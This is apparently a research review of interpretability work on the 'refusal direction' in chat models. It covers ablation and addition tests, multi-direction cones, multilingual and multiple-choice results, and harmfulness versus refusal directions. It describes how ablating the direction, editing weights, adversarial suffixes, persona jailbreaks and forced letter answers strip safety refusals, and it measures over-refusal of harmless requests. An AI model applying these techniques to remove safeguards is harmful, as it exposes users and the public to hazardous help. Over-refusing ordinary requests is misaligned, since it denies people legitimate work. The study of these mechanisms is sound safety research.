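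The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Their developers had aligned some by fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation. The test requests, 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, did not overlap with those used to find and choose the vectors. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablation made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, and addition produced refusals of harmless ones. For Llama-3 8B, the study also compares ablation with subtracting r:

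| Intervention | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers rated safe by Llama Guard 2 | Loss on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, here the unmodified model's answers to harmless instructions. Subtracting r more than doubles it. Harmless requests already lie at the low end of the direction, and subtraction pushes them beyond their normal range. Ablation only moves them to zero along the direction, so it is a better test of what happens when the component is missing. Anyone who has a model's weights can also make the ablation permanent, so refusal in an open model can be removed deliberately as well as lost by accident.

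Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because removing the component stops refusal, and sufficient because adding the vector causes it. Both terms need qualifying. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes, ablation suggests necessity for the kind of inputs tested, and addition suggests sufficiency in the context where the vector was added.

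This qualification matters for ablated Llama 2 models, where the system prompt has a large effect, as already noted for the 7B version. In the 70B version, the default prompt, which tells the model to be safe, cut the attack success rate from 62.9% to 4.4%, so something other than the ablated component was preventing harmful responses. Qwen 14B's rate changed much less, from 84.3% with its own short system prompt to 78.0% with Llama 2's.

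### From the tests to the claim

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" says more than that two interventions work. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows.

1. Harmful and harmless requests differ, on average, in whatever makes the model refuse, and r captures that difference.
2. Without the component along r, the model stops refusing, so refusal needs it.
3. With r added, the model refuses harmless requests, so r is enough to cause refusal.
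4. Ablation changes little else, so r is specific to refusal.
5. What r does under an intervention, it also does when nobody intervenes.

The effects of ablation and addition are the best-supported findings. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed the vector the same way in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, and again steered refusal in both directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating the difference in means raised the attack success rate from 1% to 65% in Qwen2.5-7B.

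Ablation lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by less than 1% on average. But all 13 models lost 1.0 to 5.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the normal Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the ablated one offered possible reasons for the secrecy. Correcting a false premise is not a refusal, so the direction seems to affect some other forms of pushback too.

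### What harmful requests have in common

A request for help cheating in an exam and a request for two benefits of college differ in topic, vocabulary and apparent intention, as well as in whether the model will answer. Chat models refuse nearly every request in the harmful set and answer nearly every one in the harmless set, so the difference in means between the two sets can't separate harm from refusal.

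The ablation and addition tests can't distinguish a direction that represents danger from one that represents the decision to refuse. If the refusal direction r represented danger, and later layers turned a strong danger signal into a refusal, removing r would still stop refusals and adding it would still cause them.

Two findings by Arditi and colleagues fit this reading. First, they took the directions from four chat models and compared them with activations in the corresponding base models. Cosine similarity was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models, although base models do not refuse. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a direction that was already there. Second, when the vector was added to Gemma 7B, the model gave harm as its reason for refusing harmless requests. It declined to list the benefits of yoga because it "can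 be dangerous and potentially harmful", and declined to list present continuous verbs because that would be "illegal and unethical".

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and say it could represent harm, danger, or no concept with a simple name. Zhao, Huang and colleagues later separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by reading activations at a different token, as a later section explains.

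### A direction chosen for its effect

The chosen vector should be expected to have a strong effect on refusal, because it was selected for having the strongest effect among as many as several hundred candidates. Testing it on separate requests deals with part of this problem, since those requests played no role in the selection. Selection by intervention also avoids the main weakness of probes, which can pick up information that the model never uses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, treats selection by intervention as the standard to meet and acknowledges that its own probe doesn't meet it.

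Disturbing the hidden states at random does not have the same effect in most models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged, but the attack success rate of Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested, rose from 22% to 45%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a similar vector for declining to answer, found no systematic change when it used random directions in Qwen3-4B. A stricter control would put 160 random directions through the same selection process and test the best of them.

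Addition needs more care than ablation because the experimenter can choose how much to add. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) varied the strength with the context and found that steering then worked with random directions too. Random directions were competitive with directions found for the purpose on six of 11 tasks, and they could weaken safety behavior, though less effectively. Arditi and colleagues avoid choosing a strength by adding r at its measured length, which is the distance between the two averages.

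The selection scores depend only on the first token of the answer, and changing that token does not necessarily lead to a refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied questions that a model can't answer correctly, where it either admits this or makes something up. Three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, each turned most made-up answers into ones that opened like refusals. Only about a third of those answers went on to refuse, while the rest returned to the content. Forcing the opening words without editing any hidden state produced the same proportion of refusals. This objection applies less to the original study because its final tests evaluated complete answers. Its ablated Llama-3 8B could also still write a refusal sentence when a user asked for that exact sentence, so the ablation had not just blocked the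 words.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a vector is the only one that works. Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors that they trained to steer refusal. The cosine similarities between the three were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet all three worked through largely the same connections between modules, and the connections found for one vector carried most of the effect of another. The selection shows only that at least one effective direction exists. The next section covers the separate dispute over whether refusal has one direction or several.

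### Whether the model itself uses the direction

An intervention can cause refusal through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own, so it doesn't necessarily show how the model normally comes to refuse. Adding a vector, for example, skips whatever computation would normally have produced that vector.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of this gap. It distinguishes three levels of evidence: correlation, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is readable at that layer. A successful intervention shows that changing the hidden states there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts. Researchers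 also need a model of what else stays fixed before they can say that a particular refusal would not have happened without r. By this standard, "necessary" in the original paper describes an average over 100 requests.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) steered a model against refusal and looked for the connections that transmit the change. Steering cut refusal from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the change could travel only through a selected 4% of the connections, refusal still fell to 9.4%, while a random set of the same size transmitted none of the effect. Blocking the selected connections cancelled the steering completely. This shows that these connections transmit the effect of steering, but not that the model normally uses them to refuse, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

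Better evidence comes from cases where refusal changes without anyone editing the hidden states. Arditi and colleagues found a meaningless string of text that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing when placed after a harmful request. Across 128 requests, the cosine between the hidden states and the refusal direction was high for the requests alone and stayed high with a random string of the same length. With the effective string, it fell close to the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. In this case, changing only the input changed both the cosine and the model's behavior. The researchers note that they tested only one such string in one small model.

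A more careful intervention could also help. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests models' explanations of their own answers, replaces a component with the value it takes in a natural run:

h′ = h + (r̂ · h_other − r̂ · h) r̂

where h_other is the hidden state from the other run. In the toy example, giving the harmful (5, 5) the harmless request's value of 2 turns it into (2, 1). The experimenter has no strength to choose, and the component never takes a value that the model would not produce itself. For refusal, the two runs could be a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject. If the answer changed from a refusal to help, the component would matter within its normal range. The rest of the hidden state would still come from the first request, so the combination might be one that never occurs naturally.

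### Contrasting refused with answered requests

Since harmful and harmless requests differ in so many ways, several researchers have changed the contrast itself. Each version holds something different constant.

| Contrast | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Chat template | Harm, topic, wording, refusal |
| Refused and answered requests from one harmful pool | General kind of request | Degree of harm, topic, refusal |
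| A refusal and a helpful answer to one harmless question | The question | All the text of the answer |

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses a single pool of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a reasoning model wrote five chains of thought and five answers for each chain. The study kept only the prompts that the model either refused or answered at least 80% of the time. Using a single pool removes the contrast between crime and college essays, but the refused prompts are probably still more harmful than the answered ones. The study also sorted individual chains of thought, keeping those that led to five refusals or to none. This is a closer comparison because the same prompt can have chains of both kinds.

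Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared the original contrast with one that uses only harmless questions. They had a model write a refusal and a helpful answer to each question, and computed the difference between the two responses' hidden states at the last token. They tested vectors from both contrasts on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

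A single direction derived from harmful and harmless requests was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, even when an instruction told the model to refuse anything harmful. It did not reliably suppress refusals when the instruction was to refuse every request. A model that declines to explain nuclear fusion because its instructions forbid all help is still refusing in the ordinary sense, but the refusal direction does not fully account for that refusal. The claim that refusal has one direction therefore holds, at best, for refusals that safety training produces.

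The contrast between answers did not yield a better direction. Even five directions taken from it failed to control refusal of harmless questions reliably. One likely reason is that the researchers read the hidden states at the end of the answer, where the hidden state for a refusal also reflects the apology and the closing offer of help. The original contrast uses hidden states from before the first word of the answer.

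Harmful and harmless sets are more practical for studying adapters because researchers can use the same requests before and after fine-tuning. The set of refused requests changes as soon as refusal weakens, so a difference between vectors computed from it before and after fine-tuning could come from the new selection of requests rather than from the model.

### The same direction in fourteen languages

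If r mostly reflected the style of English collections of harmful prompts, it should fail in other languages. To test this, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi and colleagues' requests into 13 other languages, including German, Thai and Yoruba. They gave each model 572 harmful requests per language and translated the answers back into English for the WildGuard classifier to label.

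Ablating the English direction raised harmful compliance in every language and every model. Ablating a direction from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the model normally refused. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, with the highest cosine similarities at the layer and token position where the source language's vector was selected.

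This rules out English wording as the main component of r. But r could still reflect topic, because a translated request is still about the same crime and a translated Alpaca instruction is still about college. It also remains unclear whether r represents harm or refusal, since either could keep the same direction across languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three models that the researchers examined most closely complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance to zero in most other languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The vector has less effect in a language where the model has hardly learned to refuse, so whether adding it is enough to cause refusal depends on how the later layers process it.

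Models refuse less in some languages even though the refusal direction is the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because harmful and harmless requests are less separated in those languages. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. Higher scores mean clearer separation, up to a maximum of 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups. The direction can therefore stay the same while requests become harder to tell apart along it, and a fine-tuned model could lose refusals in the same way.

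The score explains only part of the pattern, though. In Llama, Yoruba had a higher score than German (0.32 against 0.22), but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

### When the answer has to be a letter

Multiple-choice questions provide a different kind of test because they keep the hazardous subject the same but remove the refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers made the questions open-ended by removing the answer options and rewording questions that depended on them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of these open questions, Llama far more often than Qwen. When the researchers restored the options and told the models to reply only with a letter, the models almost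 never refused, even on questions they had refused most of the time as open questions. They chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on others, so a refusal did not mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

The researchers computed a refusal direction for each layer from refused and answered prompts in BeaverTails and compared it with the hidden states for both formats. In Llama, at layer 11, these were the average cosines:

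| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| WMDP questions, open format, mostly refused | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

In the open format, the cosine was higher for questions that Llama refused more often. In the multiple-choice format, that pattern vanished, and all the questions were close to the harmless prompts. If the direction represented only hazardous topics, the cosine should have stayed high in both formats, so this result favours the view that it represents refusal rather than harm. But the researchers built their direction from refused and answered prompts, which makes it more likely than Arditi and colleagues' direction to track refusal. The two formats also end in different text, which may explain some of the change in cosine.

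Removing the direction lowered the probability of a refusal on the open questions and left the choice of letter on the multiple-choice prompts essentially unchanged. The unchanged letter choice is by itself weak evidence that the direction is specific to refusal, because activations on the multiple-choice prompts had only a small component along the direction before it was removed.

The instruction about the answer's form suppresses the refusal. On questions that Llama mostly refused, the probability that its answer opened with its usual refusal token was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but no such instruction. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice made little difference, but asking for only a letter reduced the probability to about 0.05.

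Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had neither effect. The effect is small, and it can't explain the low cosines, because those heads are in layers 24 to 31 and the component along the refusal direction was already missing at layer 11. Something earlier in the network must respond to the instruction. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusal back, and all the cosines were near zero, though there were only 67 refused questions to compare.

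## Whether refusal has one direction or several

"Refusal has one direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, that no other direction can control it, or that a model represents every kind of refusal in the same way. Arditi and colleagues did not search for a second direction or compare different kinds of refusal, so their tests support only the first reading.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
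|---|---|---|
| One direction is enough to control refusal | Ablate and add one vector, then see whether more directions help | Refusals that survive the ablation |
| Only one direction controls refusal | Search for other vectors that pass the same tests | A second vector that works independently |
| All refusals share one representation | Compare directions from different kinds of refusal | Directions that differ and do not substitute for each other |

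### Finding directions by optimisation

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen, instead of averaging hidden states. They optimized the vector so that ablating it would stop refusals and change little else, and adding it would cause refusals. Arditi and colleagues used similar criteria to choose among their candidate directions.

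Ablating the optimised vectors controlled refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without any intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated, and 56.7 with the optimised vector ablated. Some of the drop in TruthfulQA scores described in the previous section therefore came from the choice of vector, not from the loss of refusal.

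### Cones of refusal directions

The researchers then looked for whole regions of working directions. They trained a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0 and at least one above it,

would control refusal. These combinations form a cone with N dimensions.

With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Adding (0.6, −0.8) would strengthen refusal along b₁ and weaken it along b₂, and the two effects could cancel. Claiming that refusal has a cone is therefore weaker than claiming it has a subspace, which would also include combinations with negative coefficients.

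Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the 14-billion-parameter one. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

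A whole cone of vectors could induce refusal when added even if only one direction mattered, because any vector with a positive component along that direction would strengthen it. Ablation is harder to explain with a single direction. Suppose refusal depends only on a direction u, and the hidden state has no component along a vector v except what u contributes. Ablating v then removes a fraction cos²(u, v) of the component along u. For five perpendicular vectors, these fractions add up to at most 1, so at least one vector would remove a fifth or less. If ablating each of the five separately stops refusals, either other directions matter too, or the ablation changes what later layers compute.

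### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Ablating a direction v doesn't change the component along a perpendicular direction r at that point in the network, but it can change the r component in later layers, which may compute it partly from the v component. Suppose a hidden state has components (3, 2) along v and r, and the next MLP adds the v component to the r component. Without ablation, the result is (3, 5). With v ablated, the hidden state is (0, 2), the MLP adds nothing, and the r component stays at 2.

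Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction when they trained a refusal vector perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction reduced the hidden states' cosine with the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the hidden states' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer considered.

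They penalised such changes during training and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each one suppressed refusal better than random vectors did, although the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed refusal further, and ablating four or more suppressed it more than ablating the difference in means did. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no such gain. This is the best evidence that more than one direction can control refusal.

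Finding several vectors is weaker evidence that the model itself uses several mechanisms. The researchers trained all the vectors on the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the difference in means, so the vectors could be different ways of forcing one behavior. They also found text that reduced the component along one of the independent directions and stopped 36% of refusals, which shows that an input can affect that direction. But they had also optimized the text to elicit an answer, so the change along that direction may not be the only reason the refusals stopped.

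The number of dimensions also depends on the search method, so finding a five-dimensional cone does not mean that a model has five refusal mechanisms. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* finds multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 with a faster algorithm, but leaves open how subspaces from different methods are related.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All the directions so far came from harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 sets of prompts, including requests for hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Others were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. For each set, the study computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the angles between these directions varied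 widely:

| Pair of directions | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and crime | 0.92 | 24° |
| General safety and crime | 0.73 | 43° |
| General safety and treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 76° |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 | 83° |

New samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with average cosines of at least 0.97, so sampling noise doesn't explain these angles. But differences in where the prompts came from may explain part of them. The general safety direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts in one collection, WildGuardMix. Most of the other directions use the same harmless prompts but compare them with prompts from other collections, so they also reflect differences between collections.

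One comparison suggests that the similarity between directions depends partly on which collection the requests came from. Five of the sets came from the CoCoNot collection, and one of those five contained unsafe requests. The direction from that set had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the other four CoCoNot directions, while the WildGuardMix safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four.

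The usual chance level for cosines may not apply here either. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in four models, hidden states at a template token shortly before the answer varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, out of thousands. In the three models with a reported chance level, cosines between unrelated directions at that token could reach 0.41 to 0.51 about 5% of the time. Gemma was not among them, but if it is similar, a cosine of 0.4 between the directions for two kinds of refusal is weak evidence that they share anything.

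Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic and format by building 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one request that the model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge, one that is unsafe, and an answerable version of each. For example, the first request might ask for a fictional person's phone number, and the second for a real private individual's.

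Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The general safety direction was much less similar to any of the non-safety directions in the table, although the models and the choice of layer differed between the two comparisons.

Son and colleagues also divided each direction into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a separate part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no new evidence because they follow from the cosine between the directions. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the shared part, which lies along the line halfway between them, has length √((1 + c)/2). This is 0.71 even for perpendicular vectors.

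Their probes are more informative. A probe trained on the safety prompts separated the knowledge prompts from their answerable versions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap only partly. The researchers suggest that the model first determines that it will refuse, then specifies the reason in the last layers. But the difference between the probes already appears in early layers, so the two kinds may be partly separate throughout the model.

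### How often a model refuses, and in what words

Two directions might differ in how often adding each one makes the model refuse, or only in what the model says when it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each set. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate above 90% on both sets.

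That similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for a difference. Results at lower strengths are more useful for comparison. At one setting, the crime direction caused refusal of 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts. The direction for treating the model as a person needed twice that strength to reach 100% and 66%, so it was weaker but had a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Qwen-7B-Chat was an exception, since its direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%.

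The wording of the refusals changed more between directions. A language model sorted 25 steered answers per direction by the reason given for refusing. In Gemma, every answer cited the model's limitations under the direction for treating the model as a person, and safety or ethics under the direction for professional advice. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of answers claimed not to understand. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, one steered answer was "I'm not sure what you mean." The pattern was less clear in Llama-3-8B, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced safety refusals (48%).

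Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed how Gemma-2-9B worded its refusals, while the model still refused more than 80% of the time. They asked for its system prompt and safety guidelines, which it already declined to give, usually by describing itself as a language model. Adding the direction from harmless to harmful requests raised the frequency of words about harm from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same length gave frequencies of 1.13 to 2.16.

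The reverse experiment, which added the system-prompt direction to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect on wording. Ten prompts per condition are too few to measure the effect sizes precisely, but the random control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would have produced the change.

### Directions built from sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large collection:

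h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k

Almost all the coefficients z are zero for any given token. Each vector d with its coefficient is a feature, and features are often easier to interpret than the hidden state as a whole. Researchers can use them to check whether different refusal directions share components.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. It averaged the vectors of the top ten features for each category and added the average to the hidden states. In Gemma, this raised refusal to between 71% and 100% on harmful prompts and between 65% and 100% on harmless ones. Sets of ten random features had much weaker effects, which did not grow steadily with steering strength. The results in Llama were less regular, and the crime features raised refusal to 98% on harmless prompts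 but only 59% on harmful ones.

To measure how much the categories share, the study listed the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features for each category. In the middle layer of the three it examined, 893 features were on all 11 lists. The study concludes that refusal has a shared core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

This overlap may overstate the size of the core. According to Khindkar and Povarova, only about 91 features are active on a typical token at that layer, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish the prompts. Overlap among the strongest features would be more convincing.

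Removing features or directions tests more directly whether different kinds of refusal are separate. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off features associated with harmful requests, refusal of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every request about itself. Switching off features associated with the model's own identity lowered refusal of requests about itself to 35%, and refusal of harmful requests only to 95%. However, the model deflected most of the requests about itself that it no longer refused, so it had mainly changed how it declined them.

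In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablating one safety direction from Gemma eliminated its refusals of requests for hate speech and help with crimes. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities it lacks, or treated it as a person. At least in this model, then, one safety direction does not account for all refusals.

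A failed ablation is weaker evidence, because the choice of prompts can matter more than the category. In Gemma, ablating the WildGuardMix safety direction turned only 2% of refusals into other answers. Ablating another direction, also estimated from 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, did so for 76%. The first direction was a poor estimate, but its result alone might suggest that the model has many separate refusal mechanisms.

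### The best case for a single direction

Defenders of the single-direction view can accept all these angles and still argue that one direction is enough for control. Wang and colleagues, who compared safety refusals with instructed refusals, tested this by adding and ablating one, two, three or five directions together. They define a behavior's dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which control stops improving, and found it to be one for safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

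A single direction was enough to control refusal, but more than one direction could do it. The researchers extracted directions in three ways, and all three controlled refusal effectively in Qwen, while two did in Llama.

Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating one direction in OLMo-3-7B reduced refusal from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. An informal forum post on seven small models reports less success with two Llama 3.2 models, which complied with only 15% and 21% of harmful prompts after a single direction was ablated. This evidence is weak because it depends on one person's extraction method and a noisy automatic judge. Cheng and colleagues were able to control refusal in the larger of these two models with one vector.

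Several effective directions can also act through a single mechanism, as the three vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared seem to do. Wollschläger's independent directions are harder to explain this way, because ablating one left the others in place and ablating several had a greater effect. But the researchers tested independence using cosine similarity, and two directions whose cosines stay unchanged could still affect the same later computation.

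The number of directions may depend on training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo-2-1B and linked its concentrated refusal directions to repetitive openings in the refusals it was trained on. If most training refusals begin with the same words, they push the weights in similar directions. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of the weight changes, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal values give 3. In the study's fine-tuning experiments, a higher stable rank made refusals harder to remove by ablation. A single direction may therefore control refusal because the training data is uniform, and developers might be able to change this.

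Together, the experiments support a limited version of the single-direction view. One direction is usually enough to control safety refusals in the models tested, but other directions can control them too, and refusals made for different reasons are not fully interchangeable.

### What a single measurement can miss

If refusal depends on several directions, an adapter can change whether a model refuses even when one refusal direction stays stable. Suppose a model refuses when a request's components along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 5. It refuses a harmful request at (4, 3). If fine-tuning moves the request to (4, 0), the model answers, but a researcher who measures only the first component sees no change.

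The opposite error is also possible. Suppose two kinds of harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (2, 0) and (0, 2). With equal numbers of each, the overall difference in means is (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees. If fine-tuning halves the second difference, the overall difference becomes (1, 0.5), at about 27 degrees. It has turned by about 18 degrees, although neither of the two separate differences has changed direction.

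Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, also needs a separate measurement. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the direction for harmful requests with the direction from refused harmless prompts to answered ones. The cosine between them was only about 0.10. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that hidden states for over-refusal spread over more dimensions than those for harmful requests, so one vector describes them less completely. An adapter could therefore reduce over-refusal with little effect on the direction for harmful requests.

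Researchers can guard against these errors by computing a direction for each category of request, tracking several directions together, and comparing any change with the variation between samples of prompts. They also need refusal rates for each category, since the average over all harmful prompts can stay the same while the model refuses less in one category and more in another.

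## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

The ablation and addition tests do not show whether the refusal direction represents the harm in a request or the model's tendency to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found a separate direction for each. The harmfulness direction appears at the end of the user's request, and the refusal direction appears a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template. A model can therefore recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. Here, "recognise" means only that the model's hidden state resembles its hidden states for other harmful requests, and does not imply awareness.

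### The same calculation at an earlier token

The harmfulness direction, like the refusal direction, is the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues used the same requests for both directions, but read the hidden states at the last token of the request for harmfulness and at the last token of the chat template for refusal. Chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens, so the processing at those tokens must matter for refusal.

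Models almost always refuse the harmful requests in ordinary tests and answer the harmless ones, so these tests can't show whether a model's hidden states reflect harm or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at plainly worded requests that a model had handled wrongly, either answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. They checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

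At the request's last token, the mistakes were grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model had answered still lay closer to other harmful requests. At the template's last token, they were grouped by whether the model had answered, so such a request lay closer to the answered harmless ones. The researchers also examined the other template tokens and the tokens just before them, but only the request's last token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model tested.

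Zhao and colleagues point out that this pattern has another explanation. The template's last token might also encode whether a request is harmful, and the model might misclassify the request at that token. The model would then refuse a harmless request because it had come to treat the request as harmful.

### Asking whether a request could cause harm

Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the usual addition test can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore used a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. It had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

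| Request | Change to the hidden states | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

The results suggest that the two directions don't both represent harm, because adding either one to the cake request would then have produced "Certainly". The last row is even stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and an increased harm signal should have left it unchanged. The two directions also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

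A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making words with a negative meaning more likely. They expected that without the fixed choice of answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". The test is therefore good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence of what the refusal direction represents.

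The difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers might conclude that the model used a single direction for both.

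### When recognition and refusal disagree

A model might refuse to answer "How to kill a Python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. If this case follows the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found, the model's hidden state at the request's last token lies near those of harmless requests, while its hidden state at the chat template's last token lies near those of refused requests.

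A model that helps a user with a crime may or may not have recognised the request as harmful. If the hidden state at the request's last token lies near those of other harmful requests, the model has recognised the harm but not refused. Chua and colleagues saw this with jailbreaks that give the model a persona to play, which lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Rewording a request lowered the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as computer code lowered both signals.

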